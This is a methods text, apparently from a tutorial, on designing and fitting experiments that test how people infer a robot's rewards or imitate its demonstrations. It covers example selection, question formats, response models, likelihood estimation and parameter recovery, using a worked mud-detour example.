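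Models may make the same prediction even when the layout is new. In the mud example, a patch with a 1-step detour is new, but the exact observer and the imitation model both predict that the robot will go around it. Ibs and colleagues therefore started people in the transfer condition from cells where the models predicted different actions.

The transfer condition may also change how people think. Imitation works badly when the layout changes, so people who know that a change is coming have a reason to infer rewards instead. Ibs and colleagues suggest that their participants may have imitated so little because it gave them no advantage. Participants faced both layouts on every trial and could prepare for the second while studying the demonstrations. To find out what people do when they don't expect to generalize, an experimenter could keep the new layout for a single surprise question at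 the end, but would then get only one such answer from each person.

### Choosing examples with SCOT and with active learning

Experimenters who compare reward inference with imitation often use one algorithm to choose good examples for each. For reward inference, the usual one is Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), by Brown and Niekum. It looks for a small set of demonstrations that would tell an exact observer as much about the reward as the robot's entire policy:

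1. Compute the optimal policy and the inequalities that define its equivalence class.
2. Discard every inequality that the others already imply, using linear programming.
3. Generate a demonstration from each possible starting state and list the inequalities it establishes.
4. Pick the demonstration that establishes the most inequalities still missing, and repeat until none is missing.

Suppose the delivery robot loses 4 points for driving through mud, and its town has five muddy patches with detours of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 steps. The robot goes around the first two and drives through the rest. An exact observer could conclude that the mud penalty is at least 1, at least 3, at most 5, at most 7 and at most 10. The second step keeps only "at least 3" and "at most 5", so SCOT shows the robot taking the 3-step detour and driving through the patch with the 5-step detour. If one journey passed both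 of these patches, SCOT would show only that journey.

In 20 random grids of 9 by 9 cells, SCOT chose 17 single-action examples on average, and a machine that inferred the reward from them chose the wrong action in fewer than 1 percent of states. People may learn less from the same examples. Each inequality compares the robot's path with one that deviates by a single action, and Lee and colleagues doubt that people make these comparisons. Someone who has seen the robot avoid mud will probably imagine it avoiding all the mud on a new route. A single deviation, however, can produce a path that avoids one patch and then crosses the next, which no reward function in Lee and colleagues' delivery task would favor. Their method samples rewards that the person might currently believe are the robot's, works out what the robot would do under each, and picks the demonstration that rules out the most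 rewards.

For imitation, Lage and colleagues adapted an active-learning algorithm that chooses examples one at a time. At each step, it tries adding each candidate to the examples already chosen, refits the imitation model, and counts the model's mistakes in predicting the robot's action in every state not yet shown. It keeps the candidate that leaves the fewest mistakes. In active learning, the number of remaining mistakes normally has to be estimated because the right answers are unknown, but here the experimenter knows what the robot would do in every state.

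In the town with five patches, a simple imitator copies what the robot did at the patch with the most similar detour. The imitator makes two mistakes after seeing a single example of driving through, and three after seeing a single detour. The three drive-through examples are tied. If the algorithm picks the 7-step one, adding the 1-step detour lets the imitator predict all the remaining patches correctly. An exact observer who sees these two examples learns only that mud costs between 1 and 7 points, and cannot predict what the robot will do at the 3-step and 5-step patches. An imitator can do well with typical cases, while SCOT picks the cases immediately on either side of the point where the robot changes its behavior.

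### When one of the candidates chooses the examples

If everyone in an experiment sees examples that SCOT chose, reward inference has an unfair advantage. In the gridworld that Lage and colleagues used, people had to predict nine actions. After the SCOT examples, the reward-based model predicted all nine correctly and the imitation model only one. After the active-learning examples, the imitation model predicted seven correctly and the reward-based model two. The models disagreed on at least eight questions with the first set and at least five with the second, which helps tell them apart. But a participant who answers most questions correctly will look like someone who infers rewards after seeing only SCOT examples, and like an imitator after seeing only the active-learning ones, even if they used a method that neither model includes.

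The examples may also influence which method people use. Ibs and colleagues hypothesized that people infer rewards when the demonstrations make this easy and otherwise imitate. They measured how well each set of demonstrations supported reward inference by the share of the policy's inequalities that the demonstrations establish, and how well it supported imitation by the imitation model's prediction loss on the remaining states. If their hypothesis is right, an experiment with only SCOT examples would show that people infer rewards from those examples, but not what they do with ordinary robot behavior.

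One remedy is to show some people examples chosen for one model and others examples chosen for its rival, then score every model on all the answers. Lage and colleagues and Ibs and colleagues both used two kinds of examples this way. Adding random examples is also useful, but a single random set might be unusually good or bad. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 sets, ranked them by informativeness and used the median one. However, they ranked the sets with the exact observer, so the median set may not be typical for someone who learns differently. Drawing a new random set for each participant would be safer for comparing models.

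### Ways of asking people what they have learned

The most direct way to learn what people believe about the reward is to ask them to rate or rank the weights. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of this kind, though for inferences about people instead of robots. Participants read about two people who might share food and rated on a slider how much the two wanted it, before and after learning what they did. The first rating measures each participant's prior, so the models don't have to fit it as a free parameter.

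As Chen and colleagues note, a single rating does not show how certain a person is. Someone who is sure that mud subtracts 6 points and someone who is torn between 4 and 8 may both put the slider at 6, but only the first is sure that the robot will take five extra steps to avoid the mud. The robot's weights also depend on how the researchers scaled the features, so even ranking them means little to a person who doesn't know the scales. It is better to ask about a trade-off, such as how many extra steps the robot would take to avoid one muddy tile, and then how sure the person is that it would take at least two, four or six. These questions still require people to put into numbers something they may know only from watching the robot.

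Huang and colleagues asked participants to pick which of four trajectories best matched the car's driving style, rather than to give numbers for the weights. Participants also rated how closely each one matched, from 1 to 7. In each question, two trajectories followed one strategy, such as merging in front of the other car, and two followed the opposite one. This format captures beliefs about a whole course of behavior, and participants don't have to plan a trajectory because the options are provided. But with fixed options, researchers can't tell if a person expected something else entirely, and the options may suggest possibilities the person hadn't considered.

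The researchers combined choice and confidence into one score: the confidence rating if the choice is right, and minus that rating if it is wrong. This is a sensible measure of teaching because being confidently wrong is worse than being unsure. It is poorly suited to fitting models because it discards which wrong trajectory the person chose. Paying people by this score would also be a bad idea. If a person is right with probability p and reports confidence c, the expected score is c(2p − 1), so they would maximize their expected pay by reporting 7 whenever p is above one half and 1 whenever it is below.

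Predicting single actions is quicker, and both reward-based models and imitation can predict the answers directly. In the study by Lage and colleagues, participants chose actions from a dropdown menu, three for practice and nine for the main task, with the examples visible beside the questions. Participants didn't have to remember the examples, so their mistakes are more likely to reflect how they generalized. But a single predicted action can fit many beliefs. Someone who predicts that a robot will turn left at a junction may think it is avoiding mud or heading for a charging station, and only the rest of the predicted route would show which. Some states also have several equally good actions, and Lage and colleagues left those states out of their gridworld questions.

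When people steer the robot themselves, the experimenter sees the whole route and gets many decisions per trial. But these decisions are not independent, since one wrong turn affects every later move, and they also depend on how well the person plans. Huang and colleagues decided against this format for driving because people find it harder to drive like someone else than like themselves. The instructions also matter. Ibs and colleagues asked people for the most cost-efficient route, which is not the same as asking what the robot would do. Someone who thinks the robot makes occasional mistakes would leave them out of an efficient route, so the experimenter cannot tell whether people think the robot is noisy or whether the noise is only in their own judgment.

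These formats show how a belief develops only if the experimenter asks repeatedly. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), 83 people watched four computer-controlled players divide points between themselves and another player. On each trial, participants saw one of the four make a choice, then predicted that player's next choice, usually with different payoffs. These predictions form a learning curve. For a robot that keeps taking the same detour, such a curve could show whether people's beliefs keep changing, as a soft observer's do but a threshold observer's don't.

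The experiment also shows how much the choice of examples affects the speed of learning. The four players were utilitarian, selfish, competitive and masochistic, and most single choices fitted several of them. For example, three of the four would take an option that gave them 4 more points and the other player 2 more. Two well-chosen observations would have identified any of them. The first is whether the player gives up 2 points so that the other gets 4 more, which only the utilitarian and masochistic players do. The second is whether the player takes 2 more points when the other also gets 4 more, which only the utilitarian and selfish players do. But observations that separate the candidates this quickly make the learning curve too short to show how people update, so a study of learning needs some ambiguous examples.

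People who are asked a question after every example may study the examples differently because they expect the question, and they may stick to their earlier answers to stay consistent. A control group that answers only at the end would show whether the repeated questions changed people's final beliefs.

Finally, one can ask people how they decided. Lage and colleagues asked this after all the predictions. One of them coded each explanation as imitation, reward inference or neither, and a second checked the codes. One participant in the gridworld thought the agent was always working towards a blue square, which counted as reward inference. Explanations can reveal strategies and features that no candidate model contains. But people may not know how they decided, or may describe a method they thought of only when asked. More than half of the gridworld explanations were too vague to code. Checking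 someone else's codes is also weaker than coding independently, and the coders should not know which examples a participant saw. I would use explanations to interpret a model comparison and to find missing candidates, not to choose the best model.

### Instructions, payment and exclusions

Huang and colleagues showed each participant only one set of examples, because a person who has learned about a robot from one set cannot unlearn it before seeing another. This between-subjects design is necessary when the sets describe the same reward. However, it yields few answers per person, which makes it hard to tell whether each person mixes imitation with reward inference or some people imitate while others infer rewards. Showing each participant several robots with different rewards yields more answers per person, but participants may carry expectations from one robot to the next, so the order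 should be random. Stanley and colleagues also randomized which appearance went with which set of preferences.

Participants need to know everything the models assume they know, and a short quiz can check this before the examples appear. Lage and colleagues admitted only people who passed such a quiz, and Chen and colleagues allowed three attempts at theirs. The quiz should cover the rules of the environment, such as whether the robot can enter mud, but must not reveal the reward.

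Attention checks come later, and participants who fail them are excluded. At the end of their main study, Huang and colleagues asked what the car's two possible goals had been, and removed the 30 of 191 participants who answered incorrectly. Chen and colleagues required people to pass one attention check and answer at least one of three memory questions correctly, and kept 1,554 of 1,564. The exclusion rates were 16 percent and less than 1 percent, a large enough difference that the choice of rule can affect the results. If a check is harder for people who saw fewer examples, it will remove more of them and make the groups less comparable, so a report should give the exclusions for each condition. The rule should also not depend on the predictions themselves, because removing everyone whose answers look random would bias any later estimate of how often people answer at random.

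Lage and colleagues paid participants $1.50 plus up to $1 for good performance, while Chen and colleagues paid everyone $5 for about 20 minutes. A bonus gives people a reason to think carefully, but it also rewards whichever method works best on the test questions, so it may change the behavior under study. If people learn after each answer whether they earned the bonus, the feedback acts as another example that every model has to include.

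Telling people where the examples came from can change what they should infer. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a short chain of orange, white and black cells. One demonstration fits several policies, but a student who knows that a teacher chose it favors the rewards that make orange and black equally good, because a teacher with other preferences would have shown a different path.

If the instructions don't mention where the examples come from, some participants may assume a teacher chose them and others may not, and the experimenter cannot tell which participants did. It is better to tell half the participants that the examples were picked to teach them and the other half that they were picked at random. Both groups should see the same examples, and both procedures should actually have selected those examples so that the instructions are true. Models in which the observer ignores the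 teacher's intentions predict no difference between the groups, so any reliable difference is evidence against all of them.

People also use features that the models lack. Lage and colleagues told participants that the agent in the gridworld navigated only by tile color, but some still thought it was heading for the center of the screen. In a second task, about treatments for a disguised disease, some people compared the shapes of bar graphs, while the models used the values of six blood markers. Instructions alone are evidently not enough to prevent this, but the researcher can also mirror or rotate the layouts at random so that position doesn't predict anything, and change which color has which cost between participants so that associations such as red with danger don't either. If people still use an irrelevant feature, the researcher can add it to the candidate models, provided the design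 varied it independently of the relevant ones.

### What to fix before collecting data

Chen and colleagues preregistered their experiments, which means that they published the plan before collecting the data. After examining where their model's predictions were off, they added an extension that they hadn't planned. They labeled it as post hoc and also reported the results of the original procedure, so readers can see how much the change mattered. For a comparison of observer models, the plan should settle the following points:

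- For each candidate model, the features, the list of possible rewards, the prior, the distance measure and the range of allowed parameter values.
- The examples and questions, the procedure that selected them, and every model's prediction for every question, with a note of any two models that the design cannot separate.
- The full text of the instructions and the quiz, including what participants hear about who chose the examples and why.
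- How participants are assigned to conditions, and which colors, positions and orders vary at random.
- The form in which the raw answers are stored. A file with only correct and incorrect answers is useless for most model comparisons.
- The number of participants and the reason for it. Chen and colleagues aimed for about 20 observations for each combination of scenario and condition, but simulated answers give a better estimate when the models' predictions are close.
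- The rules for excluding people, and whether the researchers will repeat the analysis with everyone included.
- The coding scheme for written explanations, with examples of answers that belong in no category.
- Which comparison between models is the main one, which answers are reserved for testing the fitted models, and what result would count against each candidate.

Valentin and colleagues also recommend testing the finished design on simulated participants before real ones, and changing the questions or the models if the results are unclear.

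## Turning beliefs into a likelihood and fitting the parameters

Suppose 20 people have seen the delivery robot take the 3-step detour around one muddy tile. Each then sees a new map, where the direct route crosses two muddy tiles and a detour would add 5 steps, and predicts whether the robot will go around. Fifteen say yes and five say no.

With the same four possible costs per tile as before, two tiles would cost 0, 4, 8 or 16 points, so the detour is worthwhile if each tile costs 4 or 8. After the first detour, the exact observer gives "yes" a probability of 1.00, and the soft observer (unnormalized, with the reward distance and λ = 0.5) gives it 0.71.

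An observer model produces a belief, but the data consist of answers, so the researcher has to add a response model that connects them. Someone who gives "yes" a probability of 0.71 might say yes every time because it is the better guess, or only 71 percent of the time. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, separate a perceptual model, which describes how a person represents a hidden state of affairs, from a response model, which predicts the resulting behavior. *The Relationship Between Environmental Statistics and Predictive Gaze Behaviour* applies this scheme to people watching for a ball. The researchers knew where the ball appeared and where people looked, so they could estimate the learning parameters that link the two.

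### Three ways to get from a belief to an answer

The first step is to add up the person's belief over all the rewards that would make an answer correct:

B(y) = Σ P(θ | ξ), summed over every θ under which y is the right answer

In the simplest response model, people choose each answer with probability equal to their belief in it, P(y) = B(y). This would happen if a person imagined one possible cost, drawn at random according to their belief, and answered as if it were the true one.

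Another possibility is that people favor the more probable answer more strongly than this. The softmax rule expresses it with a parameter β:

P(y) = exp(β B(y)) / Σ exp(β B(y′))

The sum runs over all the available answers. At β = 0 people answer at random, and as β grows they almost always give the answer they find most probable. With β = 5, someone whose belief in "yes" is 0.71 says yes 89 percent of the time. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) uses the same rule for choices between slot machines, with each machine's learned value in place of B(y). Some researchers put the logarithm of the belief in the exponent instead. Then β = 1 gives answers in proportion to belief, and an answer the person considers impossible has a probability of zero.

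People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with their beliefs, such as misreading the map or clicking the wrong button. The lapse rate ε is the share of answers that the model assumes people give at random. With N possible answers,

P(y) = (1 − ε) P₀(y) + ε/N

where P₀ is the response model without lapses. Under the softmax rule, people make fewer errors when they are more certain, whereas lapses are equally common on every question.

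### Scoring the fifteen yeses and five noes

The likelihood of the data is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to the answers people actually gave. Researchers work with its logarithm, because a product of hundreds of small numbers can be too small for a computer to distinguish from zero:

LL = Σ ln P(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the answer of person i. The log-likelihood of yes-or-no answers is never positive, and values closer to zero mean a better fit. Random guessing gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so 20 answers have a log-likelihood of 20 × ln 0.5 = −13.86.

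Without lapses, the exact observer gives each "no" a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single misclick would rule out the model, just as one "through" answer would have ruled out imitation in the previous section.

With a lapse rate of 10 percent, the probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.05 = 0.95 for the exact observer and 0.9 × 0.71 + 0.05 = 0.69 for the soft one. The scores are

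Exact: 15 ln 0.95 + 5 ln 0.05 = −15.75

Soft: 15 ln 0.69 + 5 ln 0.31 = −11.44

The second score uses unrounded probabilities. The exact observer now does worse than guessing, and the five "no" answers account for 14.98 of the 15.75 points it loses. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, a primer, points out that taking logarithms makes completely wrong predictions count more heavily.

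But the 10 percent lapse rate was an assumption. The exact observer gets its best score, −11.25, with a lapse rate of 50 percent, which lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.75. The soft observer's best score is −11.34, with no lapses. The exact observer now scores slightly higher, although its account of learning hasn't changed.

| Response model | Exact | Threshold, τ = 1 | Soft, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
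| In proportion to belief, no lapses | −∞ | −11.58 | −11.34 |
| In proportion to belief, 10% lapses | −15.75 | −11.71 | −11.44 |
| In proportion to belief, fitted lapse rate | −11.25 (50%) | −11.58 (0%) | −11.34 (0%) |
| Softmax, fitted β, no lapses | −11.25 (β = 1.10) | −11.25 (β = 3.30) | −11.25 (β = 2.66) |

Fifteen of the 20 people said yes, so a model that gives everyone the same probability of saying yes gets its highest possible score, −11.25, when that probability is 0.75. All three observers reach this score when the softmax is fitted freely. So would a model of someone who ignores the examples and says yes three quarters of the time out of habit. Wilson and Collins include a biased guesser of this kind among their example models. The experimenter could distinguish this guesser from the observers by asking half the participants whether the robot will go around and the other half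 whether it will drive through.

A fitted lapse rate of 50 percent means that ten of the 20 people answered at random. An easy question can test this. Suppose the same people also say whether the robot would choose a route that is both longer and muddier than another, and 19 of them correctly say no. All the observers are certain of this answer, so the single error suggests a lapse rate of about 10 percent. If both questions share one lapse rate, the best value for the exact observer is 30 percent, with a total score of −16.91. For the soft observer it is 9 percent, with a score of −15.41. The soft observer is ahead again by 1.50 points, so it makes the 40 answers about 4.5 times as probable as the exact observer does.

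Researchers can therefore compare observer models only in combination with response models. All candidates should get the same response model with the same limits on its parameters, and researchers should report the fitted lapse rate alongside the score. They can instead estimate the lapse rate from easy questions alone and then hold it fixed, though people may pay less attention to questions they find trivial. Lapses may also become more common as people tire. *Dynamic noise estimation* compares models with a constant level of noise to models in which the level fluctuates.

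### Ratings instead of choices

A slider needs a different response model because it has no small set of answers. Chen and colleagues assumed that the change u in a person's rating equals the change δ predicted by the model, plus normally distributed noise:

p(u) = exp(−(u − δ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π))

The fitted parameter σ is the typical size of the noise. Suppose people in the mud example mark the cost of one muddy tile on a slider from 0 to 8, and always choose the average of the costs they consider possible, weighted by probability. They start at 3.5. After the detour, the exact observer moves to 6 and the soft observer to 4.67, so the predicted changes are 2.5 and 1.17. If a person moves the slider up by 2 points and σ = 1, the formula gives 0.35 under the exact observer and 0.28 under the soft one.

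These values are densities, which can exceed 1 when σ is small. A log-likelihood from sliders can therefore be positive, and comparing it with one from yes-or-no answers is meaningless. The formula also gives some probability to changes that would move the slider past its end. If many people give extreme ratings, the researcher can cut the curve off at the slider's ends and rescale it so that the area under it is 1.

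Ratings from 1 to 7, which Huang and colleagues collected, come in steps that may not be equally wide. One person may need much more confidence to move from 6 to 7 than from 3 to 4. A common solution is to assume that people compare a noisy version of their belief with six cut-points, c₁ to c₆, and report which interval it falls into:

P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((c_k − B) / σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. This approach adds six parameters to fit, so it needs many more answers than a yes-or-no question does.

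### Searching for the best parameters

Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameter values with the highest log-likelihood. With one or two parameters, the researcher can try many values. For the soft observer with a 10 percent lapse rate, the log-likelihood of the 20 answers is −13.86 at λ = 0, −11.44 at λ = 0.5, −11.36 at λ = 1 and −12.84 at λ = 2. A finer search finds the maximum of −11.25 at about λ = 0.76. With a lapse rate of zero, the log-likelihood reaches the same maximum at about λ = 0.65, so the researcher has to use simulations to check whether a given set of questions can separate the two parameters.

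A grid becomes too large to search when there are many parameters. Faster methods start from one set of parameter values and repeatedly move in a direction that raises the log-likelihood. They can stop at a local maximum, a point better than those around it but not the best overall. Wilson and Collins recommend starting from many random points, keeping the best result, and plotting the best score against the number of starts to see when it stops improving. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* fitted each model 20 times per participant for this reason. Stanley and colleagues first ran simulated annealing, which explores widely at first and gradually concentrates on better regions, and then refined the result with a method that follows the slope.

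The threshold observer causes a problem for methods that follow the slope of the score. Without lapses, the mud data score −∞ for any τ below 1, −11.58 for any τ from 1 to just below 3, and −13.86 from 3 upwards. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so the search will stay where it started. If it starts below 1, it has no finite score to improve, which is one of the failures that Wilson and Collins warn about. It is better to list the values of τ at which the set of surviving rewards changes, and try one value in each interval between them. The best estimate is then an interval, and reporting a single number such as τ = 1.7 would overstate the precision.

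Parameters also have limits. A lapse rate must lie between 0 and 1, and λ cannot be negative. *Impaired Adaptive Learning in Chronic Pain Contributes to Apathy* enforces such limits by searching over an unrestricted number and then transforming it, with an S-shaped function for parameters between 0 and 1 and an exponential for positive ones. According to Wilson and Collins, an estimate at a limit often, but not always, indicates a problem. The soft observer in the table has a lapse rate of zero only because its belief of 0.71 is already below the observed share of 0.75, and lapses would lower it further.

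### One set of parameters for everyone, or one per person

Fitting a single λ to all 20 people assumes that they learn in the same way. Suppose ten of them are exact observers, who all say yes, and the other ten learned nothing from the example and guess. We would expect 15 yeses, and the best-fitting λ without lapses would be 0.65, which doesn't describe any of the 20 people.

Fitting each person separately avoids this but needs many answers per person. With one answer each, the best λ is infinite for everyone who said yes and zero for everyone who said no. Even with a dozen answers, the estimate may depend heavily on one or two slips. Chen and colleagues fitted one set of parameters per experiment, in which each participant judged 16 scenarios. Stanley and colleagues fitted each participant individually, using that participant's predictions about all four players.

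Hierarchical fitting is a compromise. It assumes that each person has their own parameters and that these come from a group distribution, which the researcher estimates at the same time. If ln λ is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the likelihood is

L(m, s) = Πᵢ ∫ [Πₜ P(yᵢₜ | λᵢ)] p(λᵢ | m, s) dλᵢ

where yᵢₜ is person i's answer to question t. The integral averages over the values that person i's λ could have. People with few or inconsistent answers get estimates close to the group's, while people with many consistent answers keep their own. The chronic pain study chose a hierarchical method because it gives more reliable estimates when individual data are noisy or limited, which is the usual situation when each participant can learn about only one robot.

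Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used hierarchical fitting for a game in which 67 people played an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, against an employer who decides whether to inspect. The models differed in whether players only learn which action is rewarded, track what the opponent does, or also consider how the opponent reacts to them. The researchers fitted people and language models as separate groups. Similarly, when participants in an observer-model study see different kinds of examples, the researcher should let m differ by condition. A single group distribution would pull the estimates for the two conditions together and could hide a real difference between them.

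Hierarchical fitting has become much easier. *Revealing Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making With the hBayesDM Package* describes free software that fits common decision models hierarchically with a single line of code, and experienced users can add their own models. But hierarchical fitting still assumes a shape for the group distribution. If half the people are exact observers and the other half guess, a single bell curve would fit poorly, and a mixture of two groups would be more appropriate. *Dynamic noise estimation* says hierarchical methods might have fitted better, but it fitted each person separately because the simpler method was sufficient for comparing two kinds of noise.

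Maximum a posteriori estimation is a smaller step in the same direction. It adds the logarithm of a prior for the parameters to the log-likelihood and maximizes the sum, which keeps a few odd answers from producing an extreme estimate. The researcher chooses the prior instead of estimating it from the group.

### When the likelihood has no formula

Some observer models are easy to simulate but have no usable formula for P(y). In such a model, a person might remember only some of the examples, consider a handful of possible rewards, and plan a few steps ahead under each. Computing the probability of an answer would require summing over every combination of memories, rewards and plans.

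Simulating a fixed number of answers to the question, say ten, and using the share that match the real one gives a biased estimate of the log-likelihood, as van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) explain in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*. If none match, the estimate is minus infinity. Adding 1 to both the number of matches and the number of simulations prevents this, but no adjustment removes the bias, which is largest for improbable answers.

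To see how much this matters, suppose we didn't know the formulas in the mud example with a 10 percent lapse rate, and used ten simulations per answer with the adjustment. The exact observer's average score would be about −11.1 instead of −15.75, and the soft observer's about −10.6 instead of −11.44, so the soft observer's lead would shrink from 4.3 points to 0.6. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn that such biases can even reverse a model comparison, since researchers often treat differences of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence.

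Their alternative, inverse binomial sampling, doesn't fix the number of simulations in advance:

1. For each real answer, simulate answers from the model until one matches, and call the number of attempts K.
2. If K = 1, the estimate of ln P(y) is 0. Otherwise it is −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)).
3. Add up these estimates over all the answers.

A match on the second attempt gives −1, and a match on the fourth gives −1.83. Individual estimates are very noisy, but their average is exactly ln P(y). The method needs 1/P(y) attempts on average, so most attempts go to answers that are unlikely under the model. For the exact observer with 10 percent lapses, each "no" takes 20 attempts on average and each "yes" about one, for a total of about 116. Without lapses, the simulation would never produce a "no", so the procedure would run forever.

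One pass over the 20 answers would estimate the exact observer's score with a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and averaging 100 passes would reduce this to about 0.3. Van Opheusden and colleagues argue that this noise is less harmful than bias, because it averages out over people and answers while bias accumulates. They recommend search methods designed for noisy scores, such as Bayesian Adaptive Direct Search. The search tends to end at a point where the noise happened to be favorable, so the researcher should re-estimate the score there from new simulations.

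The method requires a limited set of possible answers, because a simulated answer would almost never exactly match one given on a slider. It also requires a model that can simulate each answer given everything that came before. It suits experiments in which people steer a robot through a grid, because the researcher can simulate one move at a time from wherever the person actually was, instead of waiting for a simulation to reproduce a whole route. Chen and colleagues had a related problem. A language model generated the alternative actions for their observer model, so the prediction changed each time. They ran it 20 times and averaged the density p(u) over the runs, which made the variation between runs part of the model's prediction.

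### Weights whose scale is arbitrary

Sometimes researchers also want to estimate what people believed before they saw any examples, by fitting the weights at the center of their prior. The scale of the weights is arbitrary, and with the reward distance, doubling every weight and halving λ leaves the predicted answers unchanged. The log-likelihood therefore has a ridge of equally good points instead of a single peak, and a search can move along the ridge without converging.

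Stanley and colleagues found that their search often stopped too early for this reason, so they added a penalty of 0.05 times the square of each mean parameter to the negative log-likelihood they were minimizing. This is equivalent to a normal prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 3.2. The penalty is weak because a weight between −1 and 1 adds at most 0.05 to the total. They removed the penalty before reporting the scores, but they acknowledge that it pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. In the mud example, a penalty on the weights would only help if λ also had an upper limit, because otherwise the weights could keep shrinking while λ grew to compensate.

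Fixing one quantity, as the mud example does with the step cost, is usually simpler. Chen and colleagues fixed how consistently the people in their stories choose the best action, and let the weights vary. They also fitted an exponent α that controls how strongly observers update their beliefs:

P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ)^α P(θ)

Adding this exponent to the unnormalized soft observer would not let the model fit any new patterns, because raising exp(−λd) to the power α gives exp(−αλd), so the data can only determine the product αλ. In the normalized version the two parameters have different effects, with λ describing how reliably the person expects the robot to choose well and α describing how much the person learns from what it does.

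Stanley and colleagues used one fitted parameter for two kinds of noise because each participant made too few predictions to estimate them separately. Participants might have thought that a player chose erratically, or they might have been erratic themselves when predicting the player's choices. The parameter therefore shouldn't be interpreted purely as a belief about the player.

### Choosing τ and λ without human data

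Huang and colleagues chose τ and λ by simulation rather than estimating them from people's answers. They selected examples using each observer model with eleven values, spaced by factors of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000. They considered only values for which the simulated learner's probability for the car's true weights rose by at least 0.1 between the first example and the last. Among these, they chose the value that produced the most distinct examples for each model.

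The researchers reasoned that τ cannot be too large, because people can learn from examples, or too small, because people do not reason exactly. A learner between these extremes should benefit from several examples instead of just one or two. This is a sensible way to start, because the researchers needed examples before they could run the experiment. It avoids values at which a model would select almost no examples, and since the values were fixed beforehand, the researchers could not have tuned them to make a favored model win. The experiment is therefore a legitimate test of how well each combination of model, parameter value and selection method teaches.

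Huang and colleagues' procedure cannot show that people have the chosen tolerance, because it never uses their answers. If 19 of the 20 people in the mud example had said yes instead of 15, maximum likelihood with a 10 percent lapse rate would have made λ infinite, which turns the soft observer into the exact one. The procedure would have given the same λ in both cases. The grid's steps are also large. With 15 yeses and the same lapse rate, the soft observer scores −13.06 at λ = 0.1, −11.36 at λ = 1 and −15.75 at λ = 10, so a single step can turn a good description of people into one that is worse than guessing.

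For the same reason, the teaching results cannot rule out a type of observer model. If examples chosen with the reward distance teach poorly, people may not judge trajectories by reward, or they may judge them by reward but with a different tolerance than the procedure selected. The assumption that people need several examples is also uncertain, since Huang and colleagues found no correlation between the number of examples in a condition and how well people did.

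Simulation can provide starting values for fitting. In the gaze study, the researchers simulated an ideal learner on the real sequences from the experiment to find the parameter values that would make the learner least surprised. They centered their priors on these values, which the participants' data could then override. Researchers who want to teach people about a robot could similarly choose a first set of examples using values of τ and λ from a simulation, show them to a small pilot group, and fit the parameters to the pilot answers before selecting examples for the main experiment. The pilot should include some examples that no model selected, so that the estimates don't depend entirely on the initial guess.

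## Checking that the parameters and the models can be recovered

A fitting program returns a value for λ even if the answers contain almost no information about it. Wilson and Collins advise researchers to test the whole procedure on simulated answers before interpreting any fitted value. Parameter recovery tests whether fitting a model returns the parameters that produced the answers. Model recovery tests whether comparing the models identifies the one that produced them. Neither test needs participants, so researchers can run both while they can still change the questions.

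### Recovering known parameters

Parameter recovery has five steps:

1. Draw a value for each parameter from the range that people might plausibly have.
2. Simulate answers with these values, using the real examples, the real questions and the planned number of answers.
3. Fit the model to the simulated answers with the same program and settings as for the real data.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and plot the fitted values of each parameter against the true ones.
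5. Plot the errors in each parameter against the errors in the others.

The plots can show a bias that a correlation misses. If the fitted λ were always twice the true λ, the correlation would still be perfect. The plots can also show that recovery works in only part of the range. When Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 sets of choices between two slot machines, they recovered the softmax parameter β best between 1 and 10. When β was outside that range, they also recovered the learning rate less well.

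The mud example has the same problem. Twenty people who have seen the 3-step detour say whether the robot will take a 5-step detour around two muddy tiles. If they are soft observers with λ = 2 and no lapses, each says yes with probability 0.94, and all 20 say yes in 26 percent of simulated experiments. With λ = 5, all 20 say yes in 93 percent of experiments. When all 20 say yes, the best estimate of λ is infinite. We can therefore learn from this question that λ is large, but not how large.

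This may not matter if people's λ is nearer 0.5. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating over the range of values found in the real data or, if the data haven't been collected yet, in earlier studies of the same model. For a completely new model, they recommend using as wide a range as possible.

The fifth step reveals parameters that compensate for each other, such as λ and the lapse rate. Many combinations of these two fit the 15 yeses and five noes equally well. The experimenter could add a second question, again with two muddy tiles on the direct route, but with a detour of only 1 step. The robot should go around if the penalty per muddy tile is 2, 4 or 8 points, and drive through only if there is no penalty.

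| λ | Lapse rate | Probability of "yes", 5-step detour | Probability of "yes", 1-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.76 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 24% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 43% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Infinite (exact observer) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In a simulation with only the first question, the errors would be strongly correlated, so that whenever the fitted λ is too high, the fitted lapse rate is too high as well. Adding the second question breaks this pattern, because lapses pull both answers towards one half while a lower λ mostly affects the first. But with only 20 answers, the share of people who say yes to the second question would typically vary by about 6 percentage points from one experiment to the next. That is precise enough to cast doubt on a lapse rate of 50 percent, but distinguishing 0 from 10 percent would take a few hundred people.

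Leaving out a parameter to avoid such trade-offs can make the estimates of the others worse. Wilson and Collins simulated learners who also had a bias towards the left-hand slot machine. A model without this bias recovered the learning rate and β poorly. Adding the bias, which was not itself of interest, made both estimates much more accurate. An observer-model study might similarly need a parameter for people's tendency to say yes.

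The same simulations can show how many participants a study needs. If the question is whether people have a higher λ after seeing examples chosen by one method than by another, the researcher simulates two groups whose λ differs by the expected amount, fits the model to both, and counts how often the statistical test detects the difference.

### Learning the agent's preference and recovering the observer's belief

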